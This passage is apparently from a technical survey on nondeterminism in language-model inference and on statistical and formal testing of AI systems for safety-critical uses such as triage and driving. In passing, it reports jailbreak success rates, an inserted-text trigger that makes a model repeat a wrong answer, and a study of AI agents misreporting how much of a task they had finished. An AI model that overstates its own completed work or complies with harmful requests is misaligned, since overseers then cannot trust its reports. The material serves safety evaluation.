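The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still slightly affects the result of a long sum.

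On a server, the order in which numbers are added depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core of the graphics chip computes whole sums from start to finish. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial results. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and got different answers for the same row.

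The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests from all its users, it would return exactly the same outputs.

A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny numerical change can put "butter" first, and the model then continues from a different text. Rounding differences would change a greedy planner's output mainly in scenes where it rates two manoeuvres almost equally. The change does no harm if both manoeuvres are safe, but a near-tie between braking and swerving could matter a great deal.

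Thinking Machines found that cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order do not cause the variation when a language model generates text, although many people had thought so. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results matched exactly. This is good news for a vehicle with its own computer, because the batch size never changes if the planner always handles one request at a time. A new chip or software version could still alter the arithmetic, so an engineer would need to repeat the tests after an upgrade.

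### Repeatable inference and its cost

Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the three kinds of operation in which a model adds up long lists of numbers, so that each sum follows the same order at every batch size. Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest to rewrite. Standard software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into some other number of equal pieces, depending on how much work it needs to keep the cores busy. The new version always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With this software, which engineers call batch-invariant, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

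The change slowed the model. With standard software, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests on one chip. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42 seconds.

Other developers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes adding the method to the open-source program SGLang. In 50 trials per test, the standard version gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic version gave only one in every test. The slowdown averaged 34% with two of the three attention programs LMSYS tried, and ranged from 24% to 46% in individual tests with those two. If the same 34% slowdown applied in a vehicle that needs a new path every 100 milliseconds, a planner that takes 70 milliseconds per path would take 94 and still be on time, but one that takes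 80 would take 107 and miss every deadline.

At that time, LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility and hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%. The mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

SGLang can also repeat a randomly sampled answer. Its method adds noise to the score of each token and then takes the highest total:

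$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t \left(\frac{z_t}{T} + g_t\right), \qquad g_t = -\ln(-\ln u_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $T$ is the temperature, and $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. SGLang calculates the noise from a seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token, and a designer can have repeatable outputs while still using sampling.

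### Different texts and different answers

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much hosted models' outputs varied at temperature zero. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and ran each set ten times with a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

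Answers to individual questions varied much more than the averages. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% of the questions correctly in at least one of ten runs, but only 3% correctly in all ten. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on half of those questions. On a set about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs, but it chose the same answer every time on 95% of the questions. Comparing only the texts would have greatly overestimated how often its decisions changed.

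Longer answers varied more, which would be expected if each extra token adds another chance of a near-tie. Atil and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations, and its outputs did not vary. This fits Thinking Machines' later explanation. The figures are for models and servers from 2024.

### Repeated triage decisions

In medical triage, some changes in a model's answer are much worse than others. Sending a healthy person to hospital wastes time and money, but a man with a twisted testicle may lose the testicle if the model tells him to stay at home.

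For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), Cai, Bi and colleagues wrote 50 short case descriptions, half of them about patients who needed immediate emergency care. Some descriptions contained misleading cues, such as a patient playing down the symptoms. On 15 August 2026, they submitted each case three times to six commercial models, each time in a new conversation with the web interface's default settings. Two urologists then sorted the 900 responses into emergency care, a routine appointment, or observation at home.

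| Model | Cases in which the recommendation changed | Emergencies that at least one run sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Afu | 4% | 0 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 8% | 0 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 0 of 25 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 16% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22% | 3 of 25 |

For four of the models, no change of recommendation between runs affected a real emergency. The other two, Kimi and Claude, did change their advice on emergencies. Kimi gave the wrong advice in one of its 75 responses to emergencies, so it must have sent the same patient to the emergency department in two runs and elsewhere in the third. Claude gave the wrong advice in 5 of 75, spread over three cases. At most one of those cases can have been wrong in all three runs, so in at least two of them, whether Claude sent the patient to the emergency department depended on the run.

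These percentages would not apply to ordinary patients, because Cai and colleagues deliberately included borderline and misleading cases. Three runs also miss many rare changes. A model that gives dangerous advice on a case one time in ten has a 73% chance of giving none in three runs.

Repeated answers about depression in old age varied by similar amounts. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared 30 pairs of repeated responses from each of three chatbots. The recommended level of urgency differed seriously in one pair for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and four for Doubao. The two responses contradicted each other outright in two of Doubao's pairs and one of Gemini's.

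The lowest rate, 0.4%, comes from *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage. As a control, the audit ran 500 cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash at temperature zero, which gave 499 usable pairs. Two pairs differed, each between levels three and four of a five-level scale where level one is the most urgent. The control used a single hosting service, and two runs have fewer chances to differ than three, but the result shows that hosted models can vary little in their decisions between runs.

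The prompt can also affect how often models miss an emergency. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested three prompts over repeated trials on a set of cases that included two emergencies. With the plain prompt, the models always advised emergency care for both. With the other two prompts, which were modelled on human reasoning strategies, the models classed them as non-emergencies in 1% and 2% of trials. These two prompts also made the models better at recognising cases that needed no doctor, so a designer looking only at overall accuracy might have preferred them. The figures pool several models, however, and do not show how often any one model changed its answer.

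### Wrong answers that repeat

A model can give the same recommendation every time and still be wrong. Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, was the most consistent model in the urology study, but at least 13 of its 150 responses were wrong. It changed its recommendation in only two cases, which can account for at most six of the wrong responses. So it must have given the same wrong recommendation all three times in at least three other cases.

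In a larger example from telephone triage, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave GPT-5.2 the notes of 566 simulated calls to a medical helpline and asked it to choose the right level of care. It chose correctly in 47% of cases and was too cautious in 44%. After repeating runs, they concluded that the errors were systematic rather than sampling noise. Asking again or taking a vote across runs would therefore have helped little.

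They got much better results by giving the model a narrower job. In their system, the model picks a clinical guideline and answers its yes-or-no questions, which run from the most urgent level of care to the least. A fixed rule then recommends the level of care attached to the first "yes". With the same model, accuracy rose to 95%, and only 2% of recommendations were too cautious. The test favoured this system, because the guideline's publisher wrote the cases and built each one around a single question in the guideline. The model on its own had to work without the publisher's cutoffs between levels of care. Even so, the improvement came from changing the model's task, and a lower temperature would hardly have achieved the same.

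*JevOut* (2026) measured repetition more directly. The researchers had found passages of ordinary text that, when added to a question, led a decision model called Jev to switch from the right answer to a particular wrong one. They ran 100 of these cases ten more times each. The same wrong answer came back all ten times in 93 cases and at least eight times in another four, so it came back in at least 962 of the 1,000 runs.

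In the planner example from the theory, a 4% chance that one bad plan follows another was enough to reach the limit. Here the chance that an error repeats is at least 96%. The comparison is rough, since a real scene changes between decisions, while Jev received identical text each time. The 100 cases also don't measure how often errors occur, because the researchers selected cases that had already gone wrong once. But an error can evidently recur almost every time its trigger is present.

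*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of clinical questions and found that consistency and accuracy were independent. It warns that people may take repeated answers as a sign that the model is confident. To find out whether a stable answer is right, experimenters need to check it against a source outside the model, such as a panel of specialists or the patient's later diagnosis. Written cases also cannot show how often a wrong recommendation would lead to injury, because a nurse might correct it or the patient might ignore it.

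### Harmful outputs that a greedy test misses

A single greedy run shows only one of the outputs that a model could produce. Suppose that this output is harmless, but that the model would produce a harmful one with probability $q$ if it sampled. Then the probability of at least one harmful output in $k$ samples is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.01$ and 16 samples, the chance of at least one bad output is about 15%, although the greedy test showed no risk. Joshi and colleagues call this difference an "illusion of robustness". A planner draws far more samples than a chatbot. At ten calls a second, a bad plan with a probability of one in 1,000 per call has a 45% chance of appearing at least once in a minute. Whether it causes harm depends on how many bad plans the vehicle can tolerate.

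Joshi and colleagues also present a table of figures for seven models, but they describe its pattern as a result of "our simulations", so the numbers illustrate the formula and should not count as measurements. In the table, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeed on 6% of prompts with greedy decoding and on 32% if the attacker can choose among eight samples. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures are 3% and 28%.

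*The Instability of Safety* (2025) offers firmer evidence from 876 harmful requests, each put to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. The model refused in 83% of its responses, but on 32% of the requests its decision to refuse, comply or partly comply changed at least once. Part of this variation may come from the scoring, since another language model judged the responses, and the figure fell to 27% with a different judge. Because the experiment varied temperature as well as seed, its results do not isolate the effect of chance. They still support the advice of Joshi and colleagues to sample each prompt many times.

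Joshi and colleagues' broader case against deterministic inference is weaker, because they define strict determinism to exclude sampling and then criticise it for hiding what sampling would reveal. SGLang's seeded sampling combines the two, so a tester can draw 1,000 outputs with 1,000 seeds, count the harmful ones, and replay any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact replay is essential for regression testing and forensic analysis, and accident investigators need it too. They are right that determinism weakens security, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it with the same result.

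A greedy test is the wrong test if the finished product will sample. If the product will use greedy decoding, a greedy test measures the right behaviour, but only on the exact inputs tested. In a slightly different scene, the second most probable manoeuvre may become the most probable, so sampling can still reveal what the planner might do there.

### Sharing random numbers in paired driving tests

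Randomness can also make a driving system look better than it is. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into driving actions, obey a passenger's instructions. It runs each simulated scene twice, with instructions that exclude each other, such as turning left and going straight on. A system passes the pair only if it carries out both instructions. One that always turns left would succeed in half of the runs but would never pass a pair.

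Now suppose that a system ignores the passenger and turns left with probability $q$, choosing afresh in each run. It passes the pair if it happens to turn left in the first run and go straight in the second, which has probability

$$q(1-q)$$

This reaches 25% when $q$ is one half, so a system that ignores language could pass a quarter of the pairs by chance.

The remedy is to use the same random numbers in both runs. A system that ignores the instruction then takes the same first action in both, which leads to the same next scene, and so on to the end. Because the two runs are identical, at most one can match its instruction, so a pass on both would show that the instruction made a difference.

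Two runs with the same seed may still draw different random numbers. If one run uses an extra random number early on, or two processes take numbers in a different order, every later draw shifts. You et al. warn that this can happen when parts of a system run in parallel. A designer can avoid it by calculating each random number from the seed and the time step, so that a draw in one part of the system cannot affect draws in another.

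In the main simulator, six systems attempted 64 pairs with three wordings of each instruction. The best two systems passed only 1% of pairs, so luck did not inflate the results much. Among successful runs, 93% had no successful partner in the pair. LMDrive, which had the most individual successes, carried out 14 instructions under every wording but never passed a pair, so its consistency came from repeating its default behaviour. In reconstructed real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 avoided every collision and stayed on the road but also passed no pairs.

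The main comparison used only one seed, so it does not measure how much each system varies from run to run. For SimLingo, another of the systems, 15 instructions succeeded under at least one wording, and 9 of those failed under another. The change of wording may have caused the failures, but some might also have occurred if SimLingo had received the same wording again. Repeating runs with unchanged wording would provide a baseline, as the control in *EQUITRIAGE* did for triage. With a baseline of 0.4%, a bias researcher who changes a patient's gender and sees 5% of decisions change can be fairly sure that chance did not cause most of those changes.

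## Statistical testing: how many trials a safety claim needs

A planner that makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 scenes will pass most tests without a failure. The strength of a clean record as evidence of safety depends on the number of trials.

Let $p$ be the probability of a dangerous failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, the tester needs this chance to be 5% or less:

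$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds for small $p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
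| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours |

The 95% means that if the planner were at the limit or worse, a test of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular planner meets the limit also depends on what the engineer knew before the test.

A good planner can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure probability is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing, and even a planner with a failure probability one-tenth of the limit fails the test about one time in four. A tester who accepts one failure needs about $4.7/p$ trials, or about 47,400 for a limit of 1 in 10,000, and must choose this rule before the test starts.

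Bloomfield and Rushby's target for cars is $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths an hour. Showing that cars meet it would take 120 million hours of driving without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is three billion miles, which only a large fleet of robotaxis could cover.

### What a clean record is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much it should change someone's mind when red-teamers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model and find none. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compares the possibility that the model gives harmful answers at some stated rate with the possibility that it does so at half that rate. The test has 520 prompts, the same number as the public benchmark AdvBench.

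If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, so someone who started with even odds would still give the higher rate a 43% chance. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a single harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as a clean record does.

A test that better distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones helps more than a longer test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean result multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. For a vehicle, such a test might be a staged scene that unsafe planners nearly always fail. But testers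 must first measure those two percentages, and passing the scene is evidence only about the kind of fault it provokes.

### The case against relying on tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how much testing the strictest reliability targets would require. A system that just meets a target of a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

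They also examined a shortcut called reliability growth, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But rarer bugs take longer to appear, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

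In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Imagine an observer who has no initial opinion about a system's failure rate $\lambda$ and then watches it run for $t$ hours without a failure. The observer's belief about $\lambda$ now has the density $t e^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

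$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$$

A year of operation without failure therefore justifies claiming only a 50% chance of another year without failure, which is far short of a billion hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

One reply is that engineers usually have some opinion of a system's reliability before they test it. Suppose a study of the design makes an engineer 90% sure that a system fails at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, with a 10% chance that a fault raises the rate to $10^{-6}$. Three million hours of testing without failure, a thousandth of the usual requirement, would increase the engineer's confidence from 90% to 99.4%. If the possible fault would raise the rate only to $10^{-8}$, the same test would increase confidence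 to just 90.2%. Engineers therefore have to use their knowledge of the design to rule out faults that cause failures too rarely for the test to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly ask for a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation, which is much harder to get for a large neural network than for a short program.

For moderate targets, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that when they can measure it, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

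Accelerated testing can also help, mostly with systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected test time $D$ until the first failure as

$$D \approx \frac{R K t}{P}$$

where $R$ is the time needed to test one input, $K$ the number of inputs per unit of time in real use, $t$ the length of the mission, and $P$ the allowed probability of failure. With $R$ at a tenth of a second, a system that decides ten times a second needs 1.14 million years. One that decides once an hour needs 32 years, and one that decides once a day needs 16 months. A medical adviser that a doctor consults once a day might look testable on these figures, but a language model usually takes longer than a tenth of a second to answer, and somebody must then check whether the answer was right.

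Parallel computing has changed these calculations since 1993. A million simulated vehicles running in real time would cover three billion hours in about four months. This would be enormously expensive, and nearly all of the computing would simulate uneventful driving.

### Making rare failures frequent

Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for it. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of an output $y$ in normal use and $q(y)$ its probability under the altered sampling, and let $\Phi(y)$ be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if not. Then

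$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\Phi(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

For example, a language model might fail only when it picks three particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the failure has a probability of one in a billion. A tester who raises each token's probability to one half will see the failure in about one run out of eight, and counts each occurrence as $8 \times 10^{-9}$ of a failure. Over a few hundred runs, the average comes out at about $10^{-9}$. But if a second route leads to the same failure and the altered sampler almost never takes it, the estimate will be too low, and the tester may see no sign of the error.

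For a real model, the tester has to alter thousands of probabilities together, since each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, do this by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Without the penalty, the copy might produce the event in a few easy ways and rarely in any other.

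They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently, some as low as $10^{-9}$. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training, for the events where their check was most reliable, which had probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$. On the smaller of their two models, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true value. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

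The larger model had about 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also keeps the prompt fixed, so it measures only the risk from the model's random draws. A vehicle's risk also comes from the variety of scenes it encounters.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures using a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. Ordinary random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, this supports a collision probability below about 0.15% per cut-in, which would be a very weak safety claim for a truck.

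Two search methods then found collisions within 300 runs each. Adaptive stress testing, which learns by trial and error to choose position errors that cause a crash, produced a collision in 94.6% of its runs, but the collisions all followed a similar pattern. The other method trains a diffusion model on the noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together. It produced only nine collisions, but the noise that caused them was much more probable. In four of the nine, no braking could have prevented the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

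These percentages don't measure the planner's collision rate, because the search methods chose the noise, but they do help an engineer find the cause. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in five metres forwards or back, the learned stress test still caused a collision in all 200 runs, so the weakness was not limited to one exact scene. They priced their cloud computer at $1.20 an hour. At that price, three billion hours of real-time simulation would cost $3.6 billion.

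Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If one simulated drive in ten comes within five metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those comes within three metres, and so on through six levels, the last level has a probability of one in a million. At each level, the tester only has to observe a one-in-ten event. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, already used similar techniques. Their main difficulty was that real scenes vary in so many dimensions.

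Any such estimate still needs a margin of error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator whose margin is valid for a finite number of samples, whereas many standard margins become exact only as that number approaches infinity.

### Why repeats of one scene count for less

When a planner is random, the outcome of a trial depends on the planner's random numbers as well as the scene, so a test has to sample both. Running each input only once can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* found that a single model response agreed with the majority of 20 responses to the same request 92.5% of the time, and that using three responses raised the agreement to 95.1%.

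Repeating a test scene takes less work than building a new one. A tester might run 1,000 scenes 30 times each, see no failures, and report 30,000 successful trials. If those trials were independent, they would support a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, but runs of the same scene tend to have the same result, so they are not independent.

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency. As *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from inconsistency on the same task. If $\rho$ is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new scene, and if $\rho$ is 1, it adds nothing. For $m$ scenes with $R$ runs each, the effective number of independent trials is

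$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the 30,000 runs are worth

$$\frac{30{,}000}{1 + 29 \times 0.9} \approx 1{,}107$$

independent trials. They support a failure probability below about 0.27%, a claim 27 times weaker than the tester reported. Repeating the scenes forever would only raise the effective number to 1,111, whereas 30,000 different scenes run once each would count in full.

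A correlation of 0.9 is high but realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. The correlations lay between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time on about 80% of the problems. Treating all the runs as independent made the margins of error about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct margins by only 14% for the median model.

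They used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably lower the correlation. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs of varying difficulty, $\rho$ is 0.29 for a model that samples its answers and 1 for greedy decoding. Thirty runs of each input would be equivalent to about 3,200 independent trials with sampling, but only 1,000 with greedy decoding.

A tester who has seen no dangerous failures also cannot estimate $\rho$ for them. The cautious choice is to assume that $\rho$ is 1 and count only scenes, not repeats. Repeats are still useful after a failure, because they show whether the planner fails in that scene every time or only occasionally, and so how long the error is likely to persist.

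### Lumos: testing over a distribution of prompts

To count scenes, a tester must be able to draw them at random from a defined collection. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. The tester describes the possible situations as a graph whose nodes are things such as a vehicle, a barrier or rain, and whose edges are the relations between them. The program draws part of the graph at random, turns it into a prompt for the model, and has a judge mark the answer right or wrong. It then uses the number of right answers to compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a right answer, by the standard Clopper–Pearson method.

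Their driving test used two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A simulator drew each scene from the vehicle's camera view, and the model answered one question about it. The judge could be a simple text comparison because the contents of each scene were already known. Each combination of question and weather had 200 trials. The models used greedy decoding, so only the scene was random.

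| Question | Model | Right answers, clear weather | Right answers, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Llava's failure on stopping seems more serious than Qwen2-VL's sharp drop in performance on right turns in the rain, which Chaudhary and colleagues emphasise as a critical safety risk. Shown a barrier directly ahead, Llava answered that the road was clear and there was no need to stop. In the paper's example of the right-turn failure, Qwen2-VL advised against a turn because of poor visibility, although the way was clear. Wrongly refusing to turn may hold up traffic, but it is less dangerous than driving into something.

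The intervals do not separate these two kinds of error. The stopping test mixes scenes with and without a barrier, so Llava's 19–30% could include many needless stops. The correct answer is always yes on right turns and always no on buildings, so a model that always said no would score 0% on right turns and 100% on buildings. A safety claim about stopping would need a separate interval for scenes with a barrier.

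The number of trials also limits what such a test can establish. Even 200 right answers out of 200 would give an interval starting at 98.2%, so the model could still be wrong about once in 55 answers. Chaudhary and colleagues chose 200 to compare models, and the method works with any number. In a separate test of privacy, they combined random prompts with bounds on the model's output computed without sampling.

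The statistics assume independent draws from an unchanging process, so the judge must keep no memory between trials and its behaviour must not change during the test. The interval applies only to the scenes the program can generate, in the proportions the tester chose.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a safety margin from past errors. A vehicle might predict where a pedestrian will be in one second and keep clear of a circle around that point. To choose the radius, the engineer takes 99 recorded scenes not used in training, measures the prediction error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The radius is the 95th error in the list, say 0.8 metres.

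If a new scene comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling in the first 95 places, and so inside the circle. This holds however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor will need a large circle. It also holds for a predictor that samples at random, as long as the recorded errors come from the same sampling settings.

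But the 95% is an average over all scenes. If 95% of pedestrians are adults walking steadily and 5% are children running, the circle could contain every adult and miss every child. The engineer could calibrate a separate circle for running children, which takes at least 19 recorded examples for 95% coverage, but this only protects groups that somebody has thought of. Stricter coverage also needs more data. A margin that fails at most once in 10,000 scenes takes at least 9,999 examples, for much the same reason as in the rule of three.

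*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a related idea to a language model that judges other models' answers. It uses examples already marked by people to set a limit on the judge's uncertainty. Above that limit, the judge searches the web and, if still unsure, passes the case to a person. With high statistical confidence, this keeps the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives below a chosen level. That rate is also an average, so the errors could all occur in one kind of case.

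### When the test and the road differ

These calculations all assume that the tester draws trials from the conditions of real use. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that developers often already have test cases, but that these do not follow the distribution of real operation. Old cases may over-represent past failures.

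Distribution shift can make a sound test result misleading. Suppose a planner has passed 29,956 trials, 1% of them in snow. The 300 snow trials only support a failure probability in snow below 1%. If the operator moves the vehicle to a city where it drives in snow 20% of the time, its overall failure probability could be as high as 0.2%, which is 20 times the 0.01% limit the full test seemed to establish. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, add that a model's performance can decline like this without any obvious failure, while the usual measurements of the computer's health stay normal. They conclude that work done before deployment is not enough by itself to establish trust in such a system.

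An update creates a similar problem, since a retrained planner is strictly a different system and its count of successful trials returns to zero. Old results still provide some evidence if the developer can show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. This is hard to show for a retrained network, because an adjustment for one kind of scene can alter the output in others. A company that retrains every month would have to repeat the 29,956 trials every month. A hosted model may also change without the user's knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues describe their results as measurements of the systems they accessed, not permanent properties of the models.

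Simulators make it practical to run large numbers of trials, but they introduce an error of their own. Suppose that one real hour in 100,000 contains something the simulator leaves out, such as a mattress falling from a lorry. Nobody knows how the planner would react, so it might fail every time. Three billion simulated hours would then support no failure rate lower than about $10^{-5}$ an hour, which is 10,000 times the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. Warner and colleagues also assumed a distribution for sensor noise instead of measuring a real sensor. They meant the distribution as an upper bound, so that a sensor meeting the specification should do no worse. That depends on the specification covering every way a sensor can go wrong.

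### Graders that give different verdicts

A simulator can calculate whether two vehicles touched. For free text, such as medical advice, testers increasingly use a second language model as the grader, and its verdicts can vary too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked language models many times which of two fixed answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts flipped, and on 28% of the questions more than a fifth did. An average of 11 votes was needed to match the verdict of 50 votes with 95% probability.

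Some graders are much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had misreported how much of a task they had finished. The researchers repeated its verdict eight times on each of 774 cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The overall rates changed by less than one percentage point. Judging a report against a record of what the agent did is probably easier than choosing between two similar answers.

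When an LLM grader gives consistent answers, asking it again seldom reveals its mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings per item from each of seven models on a task where people had already established the right answers. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical model that treats the ratings as independent gave 95% intervals for how often the grader accepts a wrong answer, and these intervals missed the true rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data.

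When failures are rare, even a grader with a low error rate can flag far more safe answers than dangerous ones. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a grader that catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will flag about 300 safe answers and three dangerous ones in 30,000 trials. People can check those 303 answers by hand, but missed failures are harder to deal with. If the grader misses 10% of failures at random, the tester needs about 11% more trials, but if it always misses one kind of failure, such as a wrong dose in an unfamiliar unit, no number of trials will reveal it.

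*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the grader's two error rates from a small set of human-labelled answers and accounts for them when deciding whether a model meets its limit. This works well when failures are fairly common. At one failure in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 labelled answers would most likely contain no failures, so the tester could not use it to estimate how many the grader misses. The tester would have to write dangerous answers or collect them from elsewhere, and a grader that catches those might still miss the ones the model produces in use.

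## Mathematical proof: what can be guaranteed about language and diffusion models

Even 29,956 trials without a failure leave open what a planner will do in the next scene. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many scenes at once, as long as somebody can define them precisely. For a neural network $f$, a proof usually establishes a statement of the form

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

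where $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ a set of acceptable outputs. For example, $X$ might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness level out of 255 in each pixel, and $Y$ every output that ranks "stop sign" first.

### Proofs about whole networks

A program called a verifier works out limits on a network's output from limits on its input. Take a network with two neurons, each of which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

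$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

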